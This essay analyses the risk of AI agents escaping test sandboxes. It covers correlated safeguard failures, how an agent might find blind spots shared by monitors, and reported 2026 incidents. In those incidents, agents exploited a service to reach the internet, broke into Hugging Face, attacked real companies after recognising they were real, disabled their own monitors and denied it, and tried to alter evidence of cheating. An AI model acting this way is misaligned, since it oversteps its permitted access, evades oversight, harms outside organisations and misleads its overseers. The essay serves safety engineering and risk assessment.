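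### When the agent chooses the cases

Failure rates like Yang's are averages over a fixed set of cases, but an agent looking for a way out can choose which attempts to make. In the invented example with hard and easy attempts, an average of 8.3% of attempts get past both of two safeguards. An agent that tried only the hard ones would get past both 83% of the time, and past ten safeguards 39% of the time. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk, which depends on how bad the worst case is and whether the agent can find it.

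Yang did not test an adversary that adapted to the checks, and warns developers not to treat a score near 2 as protection against one. Only seven of the 560 actions (1.3%) got past both the rules and one judge. If those seven had something in common, an agent that discovered it could get past both far more often.

An agent looking for an action that all the safeguards miss normally has to make attempts that a monitor may detect. An agent built on the same model as its monitor might need fewer attempts, because it could ask itself whether it would find a given action suspicious. An agent can also create a shared cause of failure where none existed, for example by altering the monitor's record.

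### Designing safeguards to fail differently

The usual reply is that engineers can build in diversity deliberately. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design to remove them or make them less likely. They cited an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode affected all three parts of a system with triple backup. A fourth identical part would probably have failed too, but a part mounted differently might not have.

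Safeguards with different weaknesses can in theory do better than independent ones. Suppose that half of all attempts are disguised commands and half are unusual network connections. A judge that reads commands misses 19% of the disguised commands and 1% of the connections, while a network filter misses 1% of the disguised commands and 19% of the connections. Each misses 10% on average, but both miss only 0.19% of either kind (0.19 × 0.01). Independent safeguards with the same average would both miss 1%. An agent would also gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other, although it might still invent a third kind that defeats both.

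Ghanem traces this possibility to work by Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams using deliberately different methods. He argues that fixed rules, program analysers and formal proofs can restore independence for the faults they cover, because these checks do not learn their judgements from the text the models were trained on. Yang's results support this for rules, within the limits of the tests. They also suggest that a developer should first pick checks that work in different ways, then test the whole combination.

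The laboratory's operator has to judge independently too. Ghanem notes that a person who sees an AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. The laboratory could have the operator review a sample of actions before seeing the monitor's verdicts on them.

Developers could lose some of this diversity while improving their safeguards. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how fixing faults makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. If the laboratory tuned every safeguard on the same known attacks, each would improve against those attacks, but all might keep the same blind spots.

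### Measuring dependence

Engineers can also measure how dependent safeguards are instead of assuming they are independent. For a pair in which one AI produces work and another checks it, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the producer's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. If the laboratory's monitor missed 10% of breaches staged by engineers but 30% of those devised by the agent, the ratio would be 3, and the staged tests would understate the risk threefold. Ghanem acknowledges that his broader claim, that AIs with a common origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

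Failure independence is becoming easier to measure in AI-written programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies one method to twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages, a much broader test than one that uses a single anti-missile program.

Joint failures are harder to measure when they are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. To have 95% confidence that two safeguards fail together no more than once in a million attempts, engineers would need about three million tests without a joint failure. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because each was a short calculation, but one run of a capable agent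 may take hours.

One of Yang's three collections contained 129 actions that a check should have blocked, and no judge missed an action that the rules also missed. From this result, a developer can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below about 2.3%, and only for actions like those in the collection.

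## What the 2026 breaches of AI test environments show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also reached real systems during tests. The companies' accounts of these and similar cases describe how barriers, monitors and operators performed in practice.

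| Case | Barrier meant to hold | Assumption that failed | What noticed the breach | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | A supporting service offered no route out | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI's own alert came 11 days after the agents got out | OpenAI removed the service, cut outgoing access and shut down the main model involved |
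| Anthropic and OpenAI models attack real organisations during an outside partner's tests | A test environment with no internet access | Somebody had configured it that way | Anthropic searched old records, up to seven months later; the partner told OpenAI | Anthropic paused tests, added a monitor that can block actions, and set rules for partners |
| An OpenAI model posts its results publicly against instructions | A restriction on outside access | The restriction had no gap that the model could find | OpenAI, during limited internal use | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with more monitoring |

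### A route through the software service

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could get software libraries from a service that OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. That service could reach the internet, like the allowed channel in the example laboratory.

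Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

The first signs came during training on May 8, when an agent received a task that it could not finish without the internet and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the service. Other agents soon began leaving notes for each other in the service. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials. In Lampson's terms, the notes were a storage channel. By May 26, partly by using information from the notes, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

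On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. Their heavy use made it unavailable on July 4. Responders investigated, took the service offline and, on July 6, put a rebuilt version online that blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw in the service.

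On July 9, an agent broke out of its sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls, the second layer, worked as designed and blocked the agent's attempt to reach the internet, but they did not cover the route through the service, which the agent used next.

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were also more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI let them work for longer. Agents therefore seem more likely to try to get past a barrier when they have a lot of time and no legitimate way to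 finish.

### Alerts that did not end the tests

OpenAI's barrier failed several times before the break-in at Hugging Face, and people or monitors noticed three times:

- **Around May 26:** an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to exchange notes and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
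- **July 5:** another alert led responders to discover that agents had administrator control of the service. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later.

Detection had worked in these cases, but the response failed. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also reports that responders identified the exchange of notes on June 27, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

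Detection failed for eleven days after OpenAI's agents gained internet access on July 8. OpenAI stopped them after an alert on July 19 about unusual activity inside its own systems. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on July 20, when they found that credentials OpenAI had recovered from the agents' files matched those Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken.

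Even on July 19, staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underlying their environment. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent might have been able to use them to interfere with the tool, so the barrier's failure could have caused the monitor to fail too.

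The case also weakens the argument that detection forces a persistent agent to start again, because agents built on earlier progress after OpenAI restarted its tests. The agents that found a new way to exchange notes on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes and internet route were available. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left on the service. An agent's progress can therefore outlast its run, either in what a model learned during training or in files on a shared machine. To remove that progress, a laboratory may have to end the run, clean its systems and discard a version of the model.

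OpenAI eventually did much of this. It rebuilt the affected systems, removed the software service from the research environment, and initially blocked all outgoing network access. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Environments that nobody had sealed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day, it found three incidents in tests that it ran with Irregular, an outside partner that builds cybersecurity exercises. In each one, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's machines. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed left the internet open, so the model did not have to break out of the test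 environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

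The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The search missed an incident from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Irregular also told OpenAI on July 29 that a misconfigured test had let an OpenAI model reach the internet and exploit a real website. The fictional target's name had again matched a real one. Two competing developers with separate security teams were exposed to the same kind of mistake because they used the same supplier.

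Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also added a classifier that blocks an action when a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. Partners should now check that a sandbox is sealed before every test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution.

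Anthropic also searched recent tests run inside its own sandbox software. It found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach forbidden systems. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### The safeguards that were switched off

These models ran without the safeguards that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work in commercial products. The developers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and the safeguards would have blocked much of the test. Such a test depends more on isolation than ordinary use does, because fewer other safeguards remain if the isolation fails.

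Afterwards, OpenAI tested how much the missing safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

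These results suggest that the missing layers were valuable, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and already knew what the safeguards had to catch. An alert a day early would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on June 27 they had two weeks to act.

Anthropic's retrospective tests had more mixed results. The classifiers on one of its commercial models would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July. The system that reviews autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the run as causing no real harm.

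The safeguards failed together here because the reasoning the model used to justify its actions also disabled the monitor. A monitor that checked only network traffic might have caught the incident, because real traffic leaves the test environment regardless of what the model writes about it.

OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter evidence of cheating, mainly to fool the programs that graded them. More reassuringly, none of the observed attempts to change the record of the models' actions affected the logs that graders and monitors read.

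### Other breaches and later disclosures

An OpenAI model built for long tasks got past a restriction that had stopped earlier models. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI told the model to report the results of an internal evaluation only in the company's chat system, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness and then posted the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they found no way through, which was little evidence that the restriction would hold against a more persistent model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing tests before deployment had not captured the new failures it saw during internal use.

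Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in testing before release, as Axios reports.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two more failures from early October. One agent switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team because it had instructions not to send messages in the company's chat system. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. Both agents were doing internal programming work, so these detection failures happened outside a test environment. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

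In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that an internal OpenAI model had looked for other ways to reach the internet after the proxy program that relayed its sandbox's network traffic failed. A barrier therefore has to keep working even when part of it fails.

One frequently cited result does not belong with these cases. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that the UK AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. But according to Anthropic's August account, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the incident involving that model. A test with intentional internet access can measure how an agent behaves when it can reach outside systems, but not how often isolation fails.

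### Bad construction or no robust control

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 on a published scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that software enforces the barrier but an operator could reconfigure it, while a 4 means that the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox.

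OpenAI's own account supports some of this criticism. Many agents shared one credential, and the machine that agents took over on July 19 had a publicly known flaw. The measures OpenAI adopted afterwards, such as virtual machine sandboxes and stricter limits on outgoing traffic, already existed. The misconfigured tests at Irregular are even clearer examples of bad construction. Anthropic believes those incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

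Bad construction explains the July 8 escape less well. Responders had just rebuilt the service and closed the flaws they knew about, but the agents found another one that a careful inspection of the settings would not have revealed. Removing the service would have closed that route, but the agents would then have needed another way to get their software.

In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths, which a capable and persistent agent may find. He distinguishes cases in which models exploited flaws from those in which people left a route open, but draws the same lesson from both. OpenAI's principle that no single control should be assumed fully robust is consistent with this view.

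Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Coder benefits if customers worry about badly built environments, and Forescout benefits if they buy more security. OpenAI faces a lawsuit from California and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general over the incident, so it would look better if no barrier could have been enough. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and in July it stressed that its own models had used an open path while OpenAI's had exploited a new flaw. It also described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later revised that account after finding that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

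Poorly built test environments probably explain more of the known breaches than unavoidable flaws do. But the companies involved had plenty of money and expertise, and they believed their environments were sealed. A laboratory without a better way of checking its own environment should expect to make similar mistakes. The chief executive of Coder seems to accept part of this, since he also calls for automatic shutdown after containment fails.

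None of the published accounts describes a breached environment with an isolation guarantee, so these cases are not evidence that a proved barrier would fail, but they do bear on the assumptions such a proof would need. Applying Lampson's rule that a service must be either confined or trusted might have drawn attention to OpenAI's software service before the agents found its flaws. A proof about Irregular's software would not have helped if somebody had still configured the test with an open internet connection.

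### The missing denominator

The disclosures show that breaches happen, but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of comparable runs that stayed contained. Ten breaches in 1,000 comparable runs would mean a risk of 1% per run, while ten in 10 million would mean a risk of one in a million.

Anthropic has come closest. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic found only the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million gives about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the rate from the first search.

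Neither figure measures how often a barrier fails. The larger collection includes many records of work unrelated to cybersecurity, in which a model may have had no reason to look for a way out. The smaller collection mixes runs in misconfigured environments with runs in which the barrier may have worked. To estimate the risk from a misconfigured environment, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs in which the internet was mistakenly accessible. The rate would be higher than one in 23,500 if many of the 141,006 environments were properly sealed.

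Counting runs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Four of the six runs used the same exercise and attacked the same company. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one discovery could help many of them escape. A few runs in each of many environments would be much better evidence about a different environment than thousands of runs in one.

The number of breaches is uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed one, and two of its victims had noticed nothing, so other breaches may remain undiscovered. Counts also differ in what they include. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to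 Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This case would not belong in a count of breached barriers, though a broader count of alarming behaviour might include it.

Developers mostly decide what the public learns. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary scheme, which the company introduced in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Voluntary reports can show what kinds of failure occur, but a rise in their number might mean more failures, better detection or greater openness.

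Published cases also provide little evidence of how often safeguards succeed. OpenAI's timeline includes a few blocked attempts, such as one on May 8 and three on July 6, but no total. Without a total, nobody can calculate how often each layer stops an agent, or how often a second layer holds when the first fails.

Outside assessors may be able to help. In November, OpenAI announced agreements that give four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. With suitable records, assessors could also count the runs in environments meant to be sealed and the attempts to leave them, and identify the safeguard that stopped each attempt.

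## Whether to overestimate the remaining risk

Developers have not published how many comparable test runs stayed contained, so a laboratory has to estimate its remaining risk from very little evidence. Some people think it should set the estimate high, because an overestimate wastes effort while an underestimate can lead to serious harm. Others think it should make the estimate as accurate as possible and be cautious only when deciding whether to go ahead.

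### Where to add the caution

If the safeguards fail independently and at the example laboratory's original rates, the risk is one in 5,000 per run. An engineer who wants to err on the high side could adjust the calculation at several points.

One option is to overestimate the agent's capability, for example by assuming that the next model will get through the barrier in one run in 20 instead of one in 100. Babcock and colleagues make a similar assumption about motives, that an advanced AI will try to protect itself and acquire resources. They add that even if this is false, it gives a rough upper limit on how hard containment could be. An isolation guarantee makes the most cautious assumption possible about the agent, since its proof allows the agent any sequence of actions.

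The engineer could also overestimate the dependence between safeguards. If the monitor and the operator failed whenever the barrier did, the risk would be one in 100. Or the engineer could leave the inputs unchanged and multiply the final probability of harm by a safety factor, such as four.

These choices distort the laboratory's decisions in different ways. An engineer who assumes complete dependence estimates the risk at one in 100 with or without a monitor, so the estimate shows no benefit from adding one, even if it would really catch nine breaches in ten. Assuming that the agent can get through anything makes work on the barrier look equally pointless. Multiplying the final figure by four doesn't change which safeguard looks most useful, but it makes the risk from this test look larger relative to the laboratory's other risks.

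### When understating costs more

The simplest argument for overestimating the remaining risk is that underestimating it does more damage. Suppose the laboratory buys protection in proportion to its estimate. Each unit of overestimation wastes money, for a loss of 1, while each unit of underestimation results in harm that more protection would have prevented, for a loss of 19.

Let *a* be the estimate and *F*(*a*) the probability that the true risk is no higher than *a*. Now raise the estimate by a tiny amount *δ*. If the true risk is below *a*, this adds *δ* to the cost. If the true risk is above *a*, it saves 19*δ*. The expected change in cost is

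*δF*(*a*) − 19*δ*(1 − *F*(*a*)) = *δ*(20*F*(*a*) − 19)

This is negative as long as *F*(*a*) is below 19/20, so the laboratory should keep raising the estimate until *F*(*a*) reaches 0.95. That is the 95th percentile, which the true risk has a 5% chance of exceeding. If understating the risk is *k* times as bad as overstating it, the same calculation gives *F*(*a*) = *k*/(*k* + 1), which is the median when *k* = 1 and the 99th percentile when *k* = 99.

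The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the laboratory's median estimate is one in 1,000 and its 95th percentile is one in 100. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, the mean is about 2.7 in 1,000. Under the 19-to-1 ratio, the laboratory should buy protection as if the risk were one in 100, nearly four times the mean.

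Somebody has to choose the ratio, though, and no experiment can measure it. If the possible harm is irreversible, the ratio might be 10,000 to one, and the laboratory would then act on about the 99.99th percentile of its estimated risk. It would know very little about that part of the distribution, so its figure would depend mostly on the shape it had assumed for the distribution.

The percentile rule also applies only when the laboratory can adjust its protection gradually. Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to treat a model as dangerous. Suppose that treating a dangerous model as safe does 19 times as much harm as treating a safe model as dangerous. If the model is dangerous with probability *q*, caution has the lower expected harm when 1 − *q* < 19*q*, or when *q* is above 5%. The laboratory should then take precautions even if the model is probably safe, but it needs an unbiased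 estimate of *q*. The 5% threshold already accounts for the greater harm of missing a dangerous model, so doubling *q* for safety would allow for that harm twice. The laboratory would take precautions whenever its unbiased estimate was above 2.5%, as though missing a dangerous model were 39 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A second argument applies to very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the reasoning behind the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

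P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the laboratory has an argument that the risk of uncontrolled harm is one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 10%. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The total is therefore about one in 1,000, a thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A proof that harm is impossible would reduce only the first contribution to zero, so if the proof had the same chance of a serious flaw and the same risk given one, the total would still be about one in 1,000.

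A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

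They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated.

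In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody could make that argument on a planet that had been destroyed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they estimated an even lower risk than the original estimate. The case shows that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

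Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something that matters, or the calculation may contain a mistake. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. A proof checker removes most of the calculation errors from an isolation guarantee, but it does little to catch omissions from the model, such as the one that made processors vulnerable to Spectre.

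Doubt about an argument could raise or lower a risk estimate of 10%, but it pushes an estimate of one in a million up, because nearly any other value would be higher. For the same reason, the correction matters mainly for very low claims. If the laboratory's tests suggest a risk of one in 100, a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the risk is really 10% raises the estimate only from 1% to about 1.1%. The formula is therefore a bigger challenge to a claimed guarantee than to a claim that a sandbox is moderately reliable.

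The weak point is the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues agree is the hardest part to estimate. If that risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, the total risk in the laboratory's example would be about one in 90,000. But 10% may be reasonable for a persistent agent. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet one day after the company repaired its software service and resumed testing.

A laboratory can reduce the second term by finding another argument that doesn't depend on the first argument. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, would both be flawed one time in 10,000. The total risk would again be about one in 90,000. A 2008 assessment of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach to rule out dangerous black holes, giving three successive arguments that each applied if the previous one failed. But arguments can fail together for the same reasons as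 safeguards. If two arguments for a sandbox assume the same list of channels, a channel missing from the list defeats both arguments.

This reasoning supports a higher estimate, but not an exaggerated one. The one in 1,000 figure is meant to be the true probability once a source of error that the original figure left out is included. Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates, which use the most extreme plausible inputs, are not enough, because extreme inputs to a wrong model still give a wrong answer.

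### What 300 clean runs show

Clean tests are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A barrier that fails in one run in 100 has about a 5% chance of lasting 300 independent runs, so a laboratory with 300 clean runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For larger numbers of runs, this limit is about three divided by the number of runs.

The 1% bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a best guess. The 300 runs produced no failures, so the observed rate is zero. If the laboratory had started out thinking that every failure rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely, its average estimate after the same runs would be one in 302, or about 0.33%. People who expect a conservative estimate will tend to quote the 1%.

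Even the 1% may be too low for the next run, because the 95% bound allows for bad luck in the sample but assumes that the next run will resemble the previous 300. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can do something the earlier ones could not, and that such a model would get out 20% of the time. The expected risk is then 0.9 × 0.33% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.3%. This best estimate is more than twice the 1% that was meant to be conservative.

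### How caution accumulates

The main case against conservative estimates comes from a dispute about regulating cancer risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for basing its decisions on a "plausible upper bound" for each risk. The agency's staff often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and they used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. For some estimates, they assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Each assumption looked prudent on its own, but few of the officials making the decisions realised how much the assumptions together raised the estimates.

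Exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts found that using two plausible values for each of three factors produced estimates that differed by up to a factor of 35,000. Under its normal method, the agency would have used the highest estimate.

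High percentiles accumulate in the same way. Suppose five independent factors have lognormal distributions with the same spread, and an analyst sets each at its 95th percentile. If *σ* is the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm, each value is 1.645*σ* above the median on a log scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the combined estimate is 5 × 1.645*σ*, or about 8.22*σ*, above the median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × *σ*, or about 2.24*σ*. The estimate is therefore about 3.68 standard deviations above the median, at roughly the 99.99th percentile, and the true value would exceed it about one time in 8,500.

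An analyst who wants the 95th percentile of a product of five factors should set each factor at about its 77th percentile. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives 243 times the product's median, while the product's actual 95th percentile is about 12 times its median.

The example laboratory could easily overestimate its risk in this way. Its estimate rises from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000 if it assumes a more capable agent, and to one in 20 if it also assumes that all the safeguards fail together. The final safety factor of four raises the estimate to one in five. Each person who adjusted the figure may have had a good reason, but none of them would have said that one run in five would end in uncontrolled harm.

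The five-factor calculation assumes that the factors vary independently. If they were perfectly correlated, setting each at its 95th percentile would give exactly the 95th percentile of the product. Anyone who doubts that safeguards fail independently should be equally careful about assuming that errors in a risk estimate are independent. For example, a model that is better than expected at breaking through sandboxes might also be better than expected at fooling monitors.

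### Distorted comparisons

Overestimation does more damage because people exaggerate some risks more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of substance A, which is twice as dangerous as substance B. If analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may ban the wrong one. The exaggeration usually grows with the uncertainty, so the least understood risks look the worst.

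This nearly happened in the debate about removing lead from petrol. Critics worried that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA's analysts had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the normal concentration. For lead, they counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near existing levels, and they left out women when estimating deaths from heart disease. Comparing the two figures could have blocked a rule that might have prevented 5,000 deaths a year, but the benzene estimate was small even with the exaggeration.

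A similar mistake can occur when choosing between barriers. Suppose a familiar sandbox is known to fail in one run in 1,000. A new one has a 95% chance of never failing and a 5% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail in one run in 100. The expected risk of the new sandbox is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. A laboratory that compared the worst plausible figures, one in 100 for the new sandbox and one in 1,000 for the familiar one, would choose the familiar sandbox and accept twice the expected risk of the new one.

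Caution about a test can also create risk if it leads the laboratory to skip the test. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle, which restricts an activity until someone shows it is safe, "leads in no directions at all", since inaction has risks too. If the laboratory cancels a dangerous test because it overestimated the risk, it may discover what the model can do only after customers have the model. The cancelled work may also include safety research that needs a capable model.

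People who want conservative estimates could reply that an error about benzene might cause a few extra cases of cancer among hundreds of thousands, whereas an error about a capable AI might cause irreversible harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, but they say that if society particularly dreads some outcome, it should give that outcome more weight and leave the probability alone. The same advice applies to AI catastrophes. A laboratory can decide that losing control of an AI would be a million times worse than losing a week's work without changing its estimate of how likely either is.

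In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, a senior risk assessor at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration also disputes the critics' claim that people in his profession are overcautious.

A better argument for overestimating may be that developers have a motive to underestimate. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to reach the answer one wants, and a team that wants to continue training its model wants a low figure. A rule that pushes estimates upward could offset this bias. However, nobody knows how large the bias is, and a team that expects an outsider to double its figure could start by halving it. Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that officials who learn that every estimate is inflated may discount them all. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate the danger, with repeated rounds of criticism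 between them.

### An honest estimate and a cautious rule

Nichols and Zeckhauser propose instead that analysts report a range of estimates with the probability of each, and that officials base their decisions on the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the upper estimate but almost twice the most likely one. Such an average already includes a good deal of caution, because a small chance of a high risk raises it.

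This approach also makes responsibilities clearer. Scientists estimate the risk, and officials decide how much risk to accept. If scientists inflate their figures, they make part of the officials' decision without telling them. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that for some steps nobody can determine the probabilities objectively, so analysts have to ask several experts for their judgement. AI developers would have to do the same for most of the important steps.

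Nuclear engineers use a method called best estimate plus uncertainty, which keeps a strict safety limit but makes the calculation realistic. US regulators set limits for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water, including a maximum temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal cladding around the fuel. Under rules from the 1970s, engineers had to use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard figures gave. Since 1988, they have also been allowed to use realistic calculations if they account for the uncertainty and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

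One common version requires 59 simulated accidents, each with random plausible values for all the uncertain inputs. The chance that all 59 peak temperatures fall below the 95th percentile of possible temperatures is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the highest of the 59 is above the 95th percentile. If this highest temperature is below the limit, the design passes.

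The method avoids stacked caution because the inputs vary realistically and the engineers apply the 95% requirement once, at the end. It also shows how much better evidence could help. Suppose a laboratory required 95% confidence that the risk of a run was below one in 1,000. If the median estimate was one in 1,000 and the 95th percentile was one in 100, the run would not meet the requirement. The laboratory could see from the range how much of the problem was uncertainty, which it could not have learned from a single inflated figure. It could then add a safeguard or do more tests in the hope of narrowing the range.

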